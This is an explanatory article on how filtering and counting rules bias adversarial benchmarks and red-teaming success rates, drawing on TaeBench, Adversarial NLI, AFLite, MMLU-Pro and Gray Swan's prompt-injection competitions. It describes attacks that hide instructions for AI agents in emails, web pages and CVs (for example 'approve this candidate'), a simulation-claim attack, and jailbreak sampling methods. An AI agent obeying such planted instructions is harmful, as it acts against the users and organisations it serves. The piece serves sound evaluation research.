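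People again checked only the answers that the automated judge had flagged as harmful. They could not catch harmful answers it had missed, so this correction could only lower the success rates. The same choice affects the paper's main finding, that automated judges do little better than a coin toss, because the researchers tested four other judges on answers the first judge had already flagged. Those answers included few plain refusals, which are easy to classify and make up most of the output in practice. The judges would probably do better if tested on all of a chatbot's answers.

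### When software decides what is valid

In *TaeBench*, Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2024) filtered nearly a million attacks on toxicity detectors, which are classifiers that flag abusive comments. An attack alters an abusive comment until the detector passes it as harmless. Most of the filtering was automatic because there were too many attacks for people to check them all. People rated random samples of 200 at each stage to see whether quality had improved.

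| After this stage | Examples left | Rated toxic | Rated natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 936,742 | 88.5% | 79.6% |
| Removing duplicates | 475,248 | 88.8% | 81.6% |
| Removing bad grammar | 425,048 | 88.7% | 80.9% |
| Removing unnatural text | 401,782 | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Removing text judged non-toxic | 264,672 | 94.2% | 86.0% |

As with *Adversarial GLUE*, the overall reduction overstates how bad the raw attacks were. The filters removed 72% of the pool, but more than two-thirds of the removed items were duplicates. Filtering improved toxicity and naturalness by only about six percentage points each. With samples of 200, the improvement in naturalness is within the margin of error and the improvement in toxicity is only just outside it.

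The last filter kept a comment only if two language models both classified it as toxic, and it removed about 137,000 comments. According to the human ratings, there were roughly 353,000 toxic comments before this filter and 249,000 after it, so about 104,000 of the discarded comments, or three in four, were toxic and therefore valid. The estimate is rough because the samples were small, but the filter almost certainly discarded more valid attacks than invalid ones.

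Those losses are unlikely to be random. An attacker wants toxic comments that a language model misclassifies as harmless. If the models used as filters make the same mistakes as the toxicity detectors under test, the filter will remove some of the strongest attacks, and the remaining set will make the detectors look safer than they are. Invalid labels cause the opposite bias. Measuring the bias from filtering requires running the detectors on the discarded comments.

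This kind of strictness may be common. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) compared how a language model and two human annotators filtered non-adversarial factual examples. Each annotator accepted at least 88% of what the model had accepted, but the share of examples the model kept was generally similar to or smaller than the share the annotators kept. Dataset builders tend to report how many of the kept examples are good. To check how many of the rejected examples were good, they would need a separate sample, which few would have any other reason to collect.

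In *TaeBench*, training detectors on filtered rather than unfiltered attacks made little difference. Attacks from the filtered set succeeded 75.0% of the time against DistilBERT with no special training, 16.6% after it was trained on unfiltered attacks, and 14.6% after it was trained on filtered ones. For a second detector, training on unfiltered attacks worked very slightly better, with a success rate of 22.9% compared with 23.3% after training on filtered attacks.

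### What a real attacker has to preserve

The main objection to validity filters is that attackers don't have to satisfy them. Someone posting abuse, for example, doesn't need good grammar. If a filter removes attacks that would have worked in practice, the remaining ones no longer represent the risk.

How much this matters depends on why an example is invalid. One attack that Zhu and colleagues discuss changed "incompetent idiots" to "capable geeks" in a comment about Seattle's leaders. The detector correctly let the new comment through. The attacker gained nothing, so counting this as a successful attack would be a mistake under any threat model.

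In all five of its tasks, *Adversarial GLUE* discarded more examples because annotators were split than because a majority chose a different label. But an ambiguous insult can still hurt its target, who may understand it better than five strangers would. The person who wrote it may even have made it ambiguous on purpose, to have a defense if a moderator objects. A rule requiring four out of five votes removes this whole class of attack, so a model that handles it badly doesn't score any lower.

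Requirements about appearance are the hardest to justify as general rules. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) studied image attacks that have no limit on how far each pixel may change, such as recolouring part of a picture. They asked 346 people to rate how modified the images looked, and none of the six attacks produced images that passed as unmodified. A benchmark that requires images to look unmodified could reasonably exclude all six, but an attacker uploading pictures to a system that no person monitors could use any of them.

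Zhu and colleagues defend their naturalness filter by arguing that a language model can easily spot unnatural text. That may well be true, but it is a claim about the defences, and evaluators can test it. If the real system includes a detector for unnatural text, they can keep the unnatural attacks in the test and see whether the detector catches them. If it has no such detector, those attacks will get through in practice and belong in the test.

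A reasonable rule requires only what the attacker needs and what the evaluator needs to score the result. For the CV-scoring system, evaluators have to know that the candidate is unqualified, or they can't tell whether approving the application was a mistake. When annotators agree that an alteration has changed the right answer, evaluators can often correct the label and keep the example as an ordinary test of understanding.

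### When the validity judgments are noisy

Filtering examples by people's answers can bias a test set if too few people are asked, even if the question is the right one. The best evidence comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and involves no attacker.

To build ImageNet, researchers gathered candidate photographs from the web and asked crowd workers which ones matched a given label. They kept images with a high selection frequency, which is the share of workers who select an image. In 2019, Recht and colleagues repeated the process to create a new test set, ImageNet-v2. They matched its selection frequencies to those of the original set, which should have made the two about equally difficult. But image classifiers scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new one.

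Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to noise in the selection frequencies. Recht and colleagues had asked about ten workers per image. Suppose eight out of ten select a photograph. If it comes from the new candidate pool, where most images are poor matches for their labels, it is more likely to be a mediocre image that scored too high by chance than an excellent one that scored too low. If it comes from the original ImageNet, which had already been filtered, the reverse is true. A new image is therefore probably worse than an original one with the same score. This is regression to the mean again, with the two sets regressing towards different means.

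A simplified model gives the size of the effect. If n workers rate each image, the new set ends up as a blend of the intended distribution and the unfiltered pool, with the intended distribution making up this share:

n / (n + α + β)

Here α and β are numbers that describe how selection frequencies vary across the pool. If both are 2, ten workers per image produce a set that is 71% what the builders wanted and 29% unfiltered pool. Forty workers per image raise the wanted share to 91%, but no finite number of workers raises it to 100%.

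To test the explanation, Engstrom and colleagues had 40 new workers rate each image, with both sets mixed together so that the workers couldn't tell them apart. The average selection frequency rose from 71% in the original study to 85.2% for ImageNet, and from 73% to 80.7% for ImageNet-v2. Both probably rose because the workers were screened more strictly, but ImageNet-v2 was now 4.5 points below ImageNet instead of 2 points above it. The original data also supported the explanation. When the researchers rebuilt ImageNet-v2 using only five of the ten ratings per image, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14.

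They then estimated how classifiers would have scored if the true selection frequencies had matched. Reweighting the new images using the 40 ratings cut the average gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. Forty ratings still contain some noise, so they tried two ways of correcting for it. The jackknife, which estimates bias by leaving out one rating at a time, reduced the gap to 4.6 points. A statistical model of the true selection frequencies reduced it to 3.6 points (±1.5). By that estimate, flawed selection explains 8.1 of the 11.7 points, or about 70%. The model treats all workers as interchangeable, which they aren't, so selection may also explain some of the remaining gap.

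The same problem applies to adversarial examples, which are often ambiguous and typically checked by five annotators. If only half of all readers would agree with an example's original label, there is still a 19% chance that at least four of the five annotators will. If a pool contains many such examples, a fair number will pass by luck, and models will be penalized for "errors" that half of all readers would also make.

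Discarding examples on which annotators disagree can inflate the usual quality checks. Wang and colleagues report human accuracy of 85% to 92% on their curated examples, depending on the task. They calculated it by comparing the answer of one randomly chosen annotator out of five with the majority answer. But they had already removed every example with fewer than four matching votes, so the expected accuracy could not have been below 80%, however ambiguous the examples were. Measuring how clear the labels are would require a new group of annotators.

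## What happens when examples are kept because they fooled a model?

In *Adversarial GLUE*, the filter that removed the most examples required an attack to fool three models. Other researchers have built whole test sets around a similar rule, keeping an example only if a particular model, called the adversary, gets it wrong. Most of these sets contain ordinary questions or photographs, with no attacker involved, but the selection works in the same way.

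### People who write until the model errs

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) paid crowd workers to write sentences that a model would misclassify. A worker saw a short passage and a target label, such as "contradiction", and wrote a sentence to fit the label. The model classified the sentence immediately. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. If the model was wrong, two other workers checked the label, and a third settled any disagreement. The test sets contain only sentences that the model misclassified and that passed this check.

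Nie and colleagues used BERT as the adversary in the first round. For the next two, they switched to RoBERTa, a stronger model, and also trained it on the earlier rounds' examples. In round two, workers fooled RoBERTa with 16.6% of their sentences, or 8.1% if only confirmed errors count. On the finished test set, it was wrong 80.7% of the time, mainly because the test set leaves out the sentences it got right. It still got some of the test set right because the team had trained several copies of the model and picked one at random for each attempt, so a sentence could fool one copy but not another.

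Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, turned this procedure into a web platform for four tasks, including question answering and hate-speech detection. They argue that for critical systems the average case is much less interesting than the worst case. They also ask how such a test can account for models that nobody has used as an adversary yet, and answer, "Obviously, we can't". They hope that a group of good models with different designs will come close enough.

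### Algorithms that discard what a model finds easy

A cheaper method is to start with an existing dataset and delete the easy examples. The best-known algorithm for this is AFLite, which *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced and Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, tested on more datasets. One of these was SNLI, a set of sentence pairs with the same three possible labels as MNLI. With typical settings for SNLI, AFLite works like this:

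1. Train a language model on a tenth of the data, then set that tenth aside.
2. Use the model to convert each remaining example into a list of numbers.
3. Pick 40,000 examples at random, train a simple linear classifier on their numbers, and have it predict the labels of all the others. Do this 64 times with different random picks.
4. Score each example by the share of these predictions that were correct, counting only the times when the classifier had not trained on it.
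5. Delete the 10,000 examples with the highest scores, but none that scored below 0.75.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 on what is left, until fewer than 10,000 examples qualify for deletion or the dataset reaches a minimum size.

If such a simple classifier can reliably predict an example's label, the example probably contains a giveaway. SNLI has many such examples. A version of RoBERTa that saw only the second sentence of each pair labeled 72% of them correctly, compared with about 33% for guessing.

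Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI with three different adversaries. The oldest was ESIM, a model from before BERT.

| Accuracy on SNLI | Unfiltered | ESIM as adversary | BERT as adversary | RoBERTa as adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 91.3% | 74.7% | 61.8% | 57.0% |
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 78.9% | 71.4% | 62.6% |
| People | 88.1% | 82.3% | 80.3% | 77.8% |

RoBERTa's lead over BERT was 1.3 points on the unfiltered data, 9.6 points on data filtered with BERT as the adversary, and 5.6 points on data filtered with RoBERTa as the adversary. People did about ten points worse on the most heavily filtered version. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that AFLite may remove genuinely easy examples along with those that contain giveaways.

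Whereas AFLite deletes only the easiest examples, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) kept only the hardest in *Natural Adversarial Examples*. To build ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 photographs, they discarded any image that the widely used classifier ResNet-50 labelled correctly in any of ten crops or gave more than a 15% chance of belonging to the right class. Of the 81,413 dragonfly pictures they downloaded, 8,925 passed this filter. They then limited how often the same mistake could appear, which left 1,452, and picked 80 of those by hand, or about one in every thousand downloads.

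Ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% right on normal photographs of the same 200 kinds of object. On ImageNet-A, a newly trained ResNet-50 got 2.2%. ResNet-152, a larger model of the same design, got 6.1%, and DeiT-base, a model with a very different design, got 28.2%. The photographs were hard for all three models, but hardest for the two ResNets, which share the adversary's design. DeiT's training also differed, so its design may not explain the whole gap.

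### Eighteen adversaries and four datasets

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested how much the choice of adversary matters. They used AFLite to filter the test questions in SNLI, MNLI and two sets of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. They repeated the filtering with each of 18 models as the adversary, from a tiny relative of BERT to large versions of DeBERTa, one of the strongest models of the time, and then tested all 18 models on every filtered set. They trained the models on unfiltered data, so any change in a score came from the test set.

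AFLite usually deleted more than half of the test questions in its first pass and comparatively few after that. On the two datasets about everyday situations, stronger adversaries left fewer questions. On SNLI and MNLI, the number left did not vary consistently with the adversary's strength, except for the weakest model.

Stronger adversaries produced harder tests for almost every model. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on unfiltered MNLI, but none scored above 45% after the strongest DeBERTa model had filtered it. Guessing gives about 33%. Scores fell less on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, where most models stayed far above chance.

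The ranking of the models also changed with the adversary. Some of this was noise, because with the strongest adversaries all the models scored between about 35% and 45% on SNLI and MNLI, so a few questions could change a model's rank by several places. On the other two datasets, better models still tended to rank higher.

Models tended to rank lower when the adversary used to filter the test came from the same pretrained model as they did, and noise doesn't explain the drop. Nearly every model fell in the ranking, usually by several places, and none rose.

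Phang and colleagues also found that filtering favours questions on which people disagree. Individual annotators agreed with the official label 88.5% of the time across all of MNLI's test questions, but 73.2% of the time on the questions that survived the strongest adversary. Some of the surviving questions may therefore be hard only because their labels are doubtful, the problem validity filters are meant to solve.

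### Why a model that resembles the adversary scores lower

Two models can be equally accurate and still fail on different questions. Suppose models A, B and C each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. A and B share a base model, so B repeats 120 of A's 200 mistakes. C has a different base model and repeats only 60. If a team keeps the 200 questions that A got wrong, A scores 0%, B scores 40% and C scores 70%.

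Here, the keep probability in the covariance formula is 1 for every question A gets wrong and 0 for the rest. Another model's error rate on the kept questions is then the share of A's mistakes that it repeats. That share depends on how similar the model is to A as well as on how accurate it is.

*Adversarial NLI* contains a real example. The table gives the accuracy of BERT and RoBERTa after Nie and colleagues trained both on the same ordinary data.

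| Model | SNLI | Round 1 (BERT as adversary) | Round 2 (RoBERTa as adversary) | Round 3 (RoBERTa as adversary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 91.3% | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% |

BERT scores zero by construction, because the test set contains only examples it got wrong. But in rounds two and three, the adversary was not the RoBERTa model in this table. It was a related model trained on additional data, and the similarity was still enough to make RoBERTa score lower than a weaker model.

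The same thing can happen with attacks. If a company red-teams its own chatbot, keeps the attacks that worked and then runs them against a competitor's chatbot, the competitor's chatbot will tend to look safer by comparison than it really is.

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, point out that this creates a bad incentive. If a fourth model, D, answered only 750 of the 1,000 questions correctly but its mistakes were unrelated to A's, it would miss about 50 of the 200 questions A missed and score about 75%, the best result of the four. Researchers could therefore reach the top of a leaderboard with a model that differs from the adversary but is no better.

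### Filtering with a panel of models

The models above are all several generations old, but developers of new benchmarks still filter this way, often with more than one model. *HeurekaBench* (2026), a test for AI research assistants, discards multiple-choice questions that both GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet answered correctly. *EuroExec* (2026), which covers business decisions, uses one small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and keeps a question only if the model's answers meet an average of at most 60% of the items on a checklist.

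*ARCH-B* (2026) gives enough detail to show how much a filter like this lowers scores. Its developers generated 2,200 questions about architecture, tested four models on them, and sent human reviewers only the 1,013 questions that at most two models had answered correctly. Based on the published breakdown, the four models averaged 36% on those questions. At least three models had answered each discarded question correctly, so the average on all 2,200 must have been between 57% and 71%.

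A lower score does not by itself make a comparison unfair. In *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, Li (2026) measured how filtering questions with a panel of models affects comparisons between models. One benchmark in the study was MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam-style benchmark MMLU. Its developers removed questions that more than half of a panel of eight models answered correctly. If exactly four of seven panel models get a question right, the question is removed when the eighth is also right and kept when the eighth is wrong. Counting a panel model's own answers can therefore never raise its score on the kept questions, as long as the benchmark scores those same answers.

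Li estimated the size of this penalty by drawing random panels from stored test results. On MMLU, being on a panel of eight lowered a model's score by 6.5 points on average, while being on a panel of 64 lowered it by 1.0 point. On BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the penalty fell from 4.1 points with eight models to 0.4 with 96. When four of the eight panel members came from one family, the family's other models also scored lower, even though they had not voted. Their scores were about 0.7 points lower, relative to unaffected models, than with a more varied panel.

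Li then looked at the MMLU questions that the real MMLU-Pro had kept. Among the 35 models that scored at least 30% on them, only 7 of 595 pairs changed order compared with the full set, while random subsets of the same size typically changed between 1 and 8. Many weaker models scored about 25%, the same as guessing, so their order on the kept questions means little. When Li added models derived from the panel's members, 36 pairs clearly swapped places. In all 36, the model that fell behind was derived from Llama 2, whose family had four of the panel's eight votes. MMLU-Pro's developers also reviewed the questions after filtering, so the panel may not have caused all of these changes.

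Filtering with several models therefore seems to change the scores of capable models unrelated to the panel much more than their rankings. But Li's results cover only a few benchmarks, and the simulations used random panels, whereas developers choose theirs.

A filter can also fail for models outside the panel. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes a filter meant to remove legal exam questions that a model could answer from the options alone. The filter deleted the questions that one model could guess, and that model's accuracy on the rest, with the question still hidden, fell to 20.4%, which is below chance. GPT-5.6 still got 51.5% of them right. Ten of twelve other models could extract almost nothing from the options, so a team that checked only a few models could easily have concluded that the filter had worked.

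### Training on examples that fooled a model

Many people who collect adversarial examples also want to train models on them. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment that tested whether this helps. The researchers randomly assigned crowd workers to write questions meant to fool BERT, questions meant to fool ELECTRA, or questions with no model involved. All workers used the same pool of short Wikipedia passages and received the same base pay. Those trying to fool a model earned a 15-cent bonus each time they succeeded.

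For the BERT group, Kaushik and colleagues built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each, matched passage by passage. The first contained only questions that had fooled BERT. The second was a random sample of all the questions the same workers had written, including those that failed to fool it. The third came from the workers who had no model to fool. The first two sets had the same writers and instructions, so any difference between them is due to keeping only the questions that fooled BERT.

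The table gives the percentage of answers that RoBERTa got exactly right after training on each set. The adversarial test comes from an earlier project, and the other four tests come from a group of 12 outside datasets.

| Training questions | Adversarial test | BioASQ (biomedicine) | NewsQA (news) | SQuAD (Wikipedia) | DROP (arithmetic and counting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those that fooled BERT | 21.9 | 35.6 | 33.8 | 60.0 | 34.1 |
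| Random sample from the same writers | 21.3 | 40.4 | 39.5 | 65.4 | 38.1 |
| Written with no model | 12.8 | 41.3 | 44.0 | 66.4 | 24.4 |

Asking people to fool a model improved RoBERTa's results on adversarial questions by about nine points. Keeping only the questions that succeeded brought no further measurable improvement there, and it lowered results by four to six points on each of the other datasets. Training on ordinary questions generally gave the best results outside the adversarial test, except on DROP, whose creators had also required questions to fool a model. When BERT was the model being trained, ordinary questions beat those that had fooled a model by a statistically significant margin on 9 of the 12 outside datasets.

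When Kaushik and colleagues mixed the new questions into an existing training set of 23,100, the disadvantage of adversarial questions shrank on some datasets but not on others. Phang and colleagues mention later work by Wallace and colleagues in which models did better after training on many rounds of adversarial data, so the losses from a single round may not be permanent.

Algorithmic filtering has also had mixed results. Le Bras and colleagues found that RoBERTa did much better on a test designed to detect reliance on simple shortcuts when it was trained on SNLI examples that survived AFLite than when it was trained on a random sample of the same size. An image classifier trained on the filtered 40% of ImageNet got 10.4% of ImageNet-A right, compared with 8.5% after training on a random 40% and 20.6% after training on all of ImageNet. Discarding 60% of the images therefore lowered accuracy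 far more than choosing the hard ones raised it.

### The questions that go missing

The fooling questions likely made poor training data partly because some kinds of question were rare among them. Of 1,130 questions written without a model, 148 began with "when", compared with 103 in an equally large random sample from people trying to fool BERT and only 50 among the questions that succeeded. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so workers wrote fewer questions about them, and keeping only the successful questions then cut the number by about half.

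Bowman and Dahl's main objection to using these test sets as benchmarks is that filtering can remove examples that test essential skills because the model used for filtering already has those skills. A later model that has lost one of them will not lose any points. Similarly, a new CV-scoring system might obey the crude hidden line "approve this candidate", which its predecessor ignored. A test set made only of attacks that beat the predecessor would not contain that line, so the new system could look just as safe.

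People usually defend this selection by saying that easy questions no longer separate strong models. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) started with 599 tasks, but leading models scored so consistently high on them that it was hard to tell the models apart. Its developers kept only the groups of tasks that were hardest for three of those models.

Bowman and Dahl accept that improvements are harder to detect when models already score highly. An improvement from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of a model's errors as one from 80% to 81%, but a test needs far more questions to detect it. They estimate 100 times as many. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives only about twelve times as many, which is still expensive if experts have to write and check every question. Bowman and Dahl would rather pay for larger or harder tests than select questions because a particular model fails them.

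The damage from deleting questions depends on which models could answer them. If every model in a comparison gets a question right, removing it raises all their error rates but can't change their ranking. The ranking can change when the adversary gets a question right and some of the other models don't, and a team can only find this out by running those models on the full set. Kiela and colleagues recommend testing on both adversarial and ordinary data, with the ordinary data preferably produced naturally by people, so that an evaluation covers both the worst case and the average case.

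## How far do red-team benchmarks depart from the attempts they came from?

Researchers usually publish test sets without the examples they rejected, so others can't check how the filtering changed the results. Red-teaming competitions are a partial exception, because the contest website logs failed attempts as well as successful ones. Gray Swan, an AI security company, has run two large competitions and built a benchmark from each.

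The more recent one was the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the source of the concealment rule in the CV example. Contestants hid instructions in emails, web pages, code and other material that an AI agent would read. Dziemian (2026) reports in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that 464 people spent three weeks attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios, with $40,000 in prizes.

### From 271,588 attempts to 2,679 attacks

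| Stage | Number | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 271,588 | 100% |
| Submissions | 67,634 | 24.9% |
| Successes | 8,648 | 3.2% |
| Attacks in the benchmark | 2,679 | 1.0% |

Contestants succeeded in 3.2% of attempts, or 12.8% of submissions. The organisers used attempts as their denominator, which is better for comparing models because the rate per submission depends partly on how selective the contestants were. If they had submitted only the attempts they felt sure of, the rate per submission would have been much higher with no change in the models.

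The 3.2% figure counts the 203,954 unsubmitted attempts as failures, although no judge looked at them. Most probably did fail, because contestants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit. They also seem to have submitted doubtful cases freely, since seven out of eight submissions failed. If judges would have accepted 1% of the unsubmitted attempts, the overall rate would be 3.9%. Judging a random sample of a few thousand would be enough to estimate how many succeeded.

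The definition of success made a bigger difference, because an attempt counted only if the agent carried out the action and its reply also met the written criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, carried out the action in about 16% of attempts, and its replies met the criteria in about 53% of those, so its published rate is 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, carried out the action in about 2% of attempts, and its replies met the criteria in only 24% of those, so its rate is 0.5%. Gemini looks 17 times as vulnerable as Claude with the reply criteria and about eight times as vulnerable without them. The second comparison is the relevant one for an agent that runs overnight with nobody reading its replies.

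To build the benchmark, the organisers removed duplicates from the successful attacks and sampled up to nine for each combination of model and scenario. They then ran the sampled attacks against the 13 original models and two others.

### Success rates on the kept attacks

| Model | Competition, all attempts | Benchmark, kept attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.8% | 30% |
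| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 45% |

Curation multiplied these rates by roughly five or six. Some increase was inevitable, because every kept attack had succeeded against at least one model, while the competition rates also count failed attempts. The models stayed in roughly the same order, with the Claude models the most robust, followed by Grok 4 and the GPT models.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the worst rate in the competition by a large margin, but Qwen3 VL 235B, at 53%, and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier, at 51%, did worse on the benchmark. One likely reason is that the benchmark includes few attacks of the kind Gemini handled worst. When Gemini operated a computer through the screen, 16.2% of attempts succeeded, compared with 8.9% when it called software tools. Only 230 of the 2,679 kept attacks, or about 9%, involve operating a computer.

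The benchmark also compares models more fairly, because models with the same abilities face the same attacks. In the competition, contestants chose which models to attack and how, so each model faced different attempts. The benchmark's mixture of attacks is artificial, however. A company that wants an agent to operate a web browser would learn more from the 16.2% figure than from either overall ranking.

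The organisers also tested each model on the attacks that had beaten it in the competition. This matters most for Opus 4.5, the strongest model, which failed against about 67 of the 2,679 attacks. The test included 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 in the competition, and at least half of them worked again. Without those 44, its failure rate would be at most 1.7% instead of 2.5%. Removing the attacks that had beaten Gemini in the competition would barely change its 45% failure rate, because so many attacks found on other models also beat it.

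Many attacks failed when the organisers reran them on the same model they had beaten. The rerun success rate was 50% or higher for the Claude and GPT models, about the same as for several weaker models. Some of the decline is regression to the mean, because the organisers had tried each attack only once per model during the competition. But the success filter did find much stronger attacks. If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had been equally likely to work, the rerun rate would have been about 0.5%, the same as in the competition, instead of at least 50%.

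### Most of the kept attacks came from weaker models

Gemini accounted for 344 of the kept attacks and Opus 4.5 for 44. Together, 23% of the benchmark came from the five Claude and GPT models, and 70% came from the seven largest contributors.

Without the cap of nine, the imbalance would have been worse. Contestants beat Gemini roughly 1,700 times and Opus 4.5, the strongest model, roughly 60 times. With the cap, a success against Opus had about a 73% chance of entering the benchmark, compared with 21% for a success against Gemini, but successful attacks on Opus were still rare in the benchmark.

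Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 were much stronger than those that had beaten Qwen. The transfer rate is the share of attacks found on one or more models that succeed against a given model. The Opus attacks transferred to every other model at rates of 44% to 81%. The Qwen attacks had a transfer rate of 0% against Opus 4.5 and 1% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 25% to 64% against more vulnerable models. The Opus rates are uncertain because they are based on only 44 attacks. A measured rate of 44% is compatible with a true rate of about 30% to 58%.

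Someone could therefore use the same pool to build a benchmark on which Opus 4.5 never fails, by keeping only the attacks found on Qwen, or one on which it fails at least half the time, by keeping only those found on Opus 4.5 itself. Its actual score of 2.5% comes from a mixture dominated by attacks on weaker models. According to *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, attacks on robust models were particularly likely to transfer to weaker ones, "but not the other way around". A team that wants a hard test for future models should probably give much more weight to the few attacks that succeed against the best current models.

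The attacks also came mostly from a small group, with the 50 most active contestants accounting for about 88% of the attempts, submissions and successes. One contestant supplied 63 nearly identical attacks, all based on the claim that the agent was inside a simulation. Together, these worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. If that person had not entered, the benchmark might have looked noticeably different.

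This concentration makes the published error margins too narrow. The organisers report a success rate of 4.82% for scenarios where agents call software tools, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. The interval is so narrow that they appear to have treated every attempt as independent. But a contestant who finds something that works will use it again, so a thousand attempts by one person provide much less information than a thousand by different people.

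The organisers warn that contestants spread their effort unevenly across models and strategies, and that the absolute rates do not measure how secure a model is in real deployments. Dziemian makes the stronger claim that a 0.5% success rate is a serious exposure because agents may process thousands of external inputs a day. The danger may well be serious, but the calculation also needs the share of those inputs that are attacks. At this rate, an agent that reads 2,000 emails a day would suffer ten successful attacks a day only if every email were an attack written by someone as skilled and well informed as the contestants.

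### One competition with four success rates

Gray Swan's earlier competition ran for a month in spring 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 scenarios. About 62,000 of their roughly 1.8 million attempts succeeded (3.4%), but the paper's results table gives an overall attack success rate of 12.7%.

Both figures can be right because they have different denominators. The 3.4% is successes divided by attempts, while the paper defines its rate as successes divided by user sessions. A contestant who fails three times and succeeds on the fourth try in one session has a success rate of 25% per attempt and 100% per session. If the two published rates are based on the same successes, there were about 490,000 sessions, averaging 3.7 attempts each.

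In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the same competition, Zou gave two more figures: one violation in every 25 chats (4%) and a success rate of 100%.

| Success rate | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 3.4% | Successes per attempt |
| 4% | Successes per chat, as a round figure |
| 12.7% | Successes per user session |
| 100% | Share of target behaviours that contestants triggered at least once |

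The 100% figure is true but not very informative. Contestants made 1.8 million attempts, and they failed on a target behaviour only if none of them elicited it in a month. A model that produced the target behaviour once in 50,000 attempts and one that produced it every second time would both score 100%.

The 12.7% is also an average over two kinds of attack. Contestants succeeded in 5.7% of sessions when they typed to the agent directly, and in 27.1% when they planted text in material the agent would read. The overall figure implies that about a third of sessions used planted text. If contestants had preferred planted text, the overall success rate against the same models would have been much higher.

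The 27.1% from 2025 is about eight times the 3.2% from the later Arena, which also used planted text, but comparing them can't establish whether AI agents became safer in that time, because the first figure counts sessions and the second counts attempts. The Arena also required concealment, and the models and scenarios were different.

The Agent Red Teaming benchmark kept 4,700 attacks, about one in 13 successes or one in 380 attempts. The stricter judge and the cap of five attacks per model-behaviour pair accounted for most of the reduction. With 22 models and 44 behaviours, the cap allowed at most 4,840 attacks, so nearly every pair reached it. The benchmark therefore contains almost as many attacks on robust models as on weak ones, unlike the Arena's benchmark. This makes it a harder test for a strong model, regardless of the quality of individual attacks.

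When the organisers ran the benchmark on 19 models, one attack per behaviour triggered between 20% and 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model. Ten attacks per behaviour brought most models close to 100%. Seen alone, these results could easily mislead a reader into thinking that an ordinary attempt against an AI agent succeeded about half the time.

### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues specify what a success rate estimates by using a version of the threat model with three parts. These are a precise definition of success, a distribution of goals (what attackers want and how often they want it), and the conditions, such as what the attacker knows and can do. The evaluator then needs a judge to apply the definition and a counting rule to turn the verdicts into a single rate.

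In the Arena, an attack succeeds if it produces both a harmful action and a reply that meets the criteria, as judged by programs and language models. Contestants can see the whole conversation and the target action. The success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts, so each scenario counts in proportion to how often contestants attacked it. Changing any of these changes what the rate measures, so a different number may be a correct measurement of something else.

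Chouldechova and colleagues liken the usual practice to a medical study that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Doctors would reject that comparison no matter how many patients took part. Red-teaming papers make similar comparisons, and often describe their counting rules too vaguely for readers to notice.

Small changes in test conditions can greatly change an attack's success rate. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* reports an attack on Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, that succeeded on 77% of requests with the standard system message (the developer's instructions that come before the user's request) and 47% without it. Two teams could run the same attack on the same model and get these two results, each believing it had followed the normal procedure.

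### One try or the best of many

The example in which a 1% chance becomes 98% comes from a published comparison of two jailbreaks on Llama 2 13B Chat. The first, GCG, takes 500 steps to search for a string of characters to add to a harmful request. The researchers sent the final version once and judged the reply. The second, Generation Exploitation, leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control the randomness of the model's output. The researchers collected eight replies at each of 49 settings, 392 per request, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one for judging. They reported success rates of 31% for GCG and 89% for Generation Exploitation, and concluded that Generation Exploitation was more effective.

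A request that works only 1% of the time will almost always succeed at least once in 392 tries, so the two rates are not comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also give GCG 392 tries, using the strings it produced during optimization.

To test whether the random settings made Llama 2 more vulnerable, they also sent each of 100 harmful requests 49 times at each setting. The success rate for a single reply stayed at about 20% except at the most random settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose steadily as the settings became more random.

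This can happen because, as with the polished CV attacks, a 20% success rate for one try can arise in two ways. If 20 of the 100 requests always work and the rest never do, the best-of-49 rate is still 20%, but if every request works one time in five, it is almost 100%. More randomness moves a model from the first situation towards the second by giving a small chance of working to many requests that had none.

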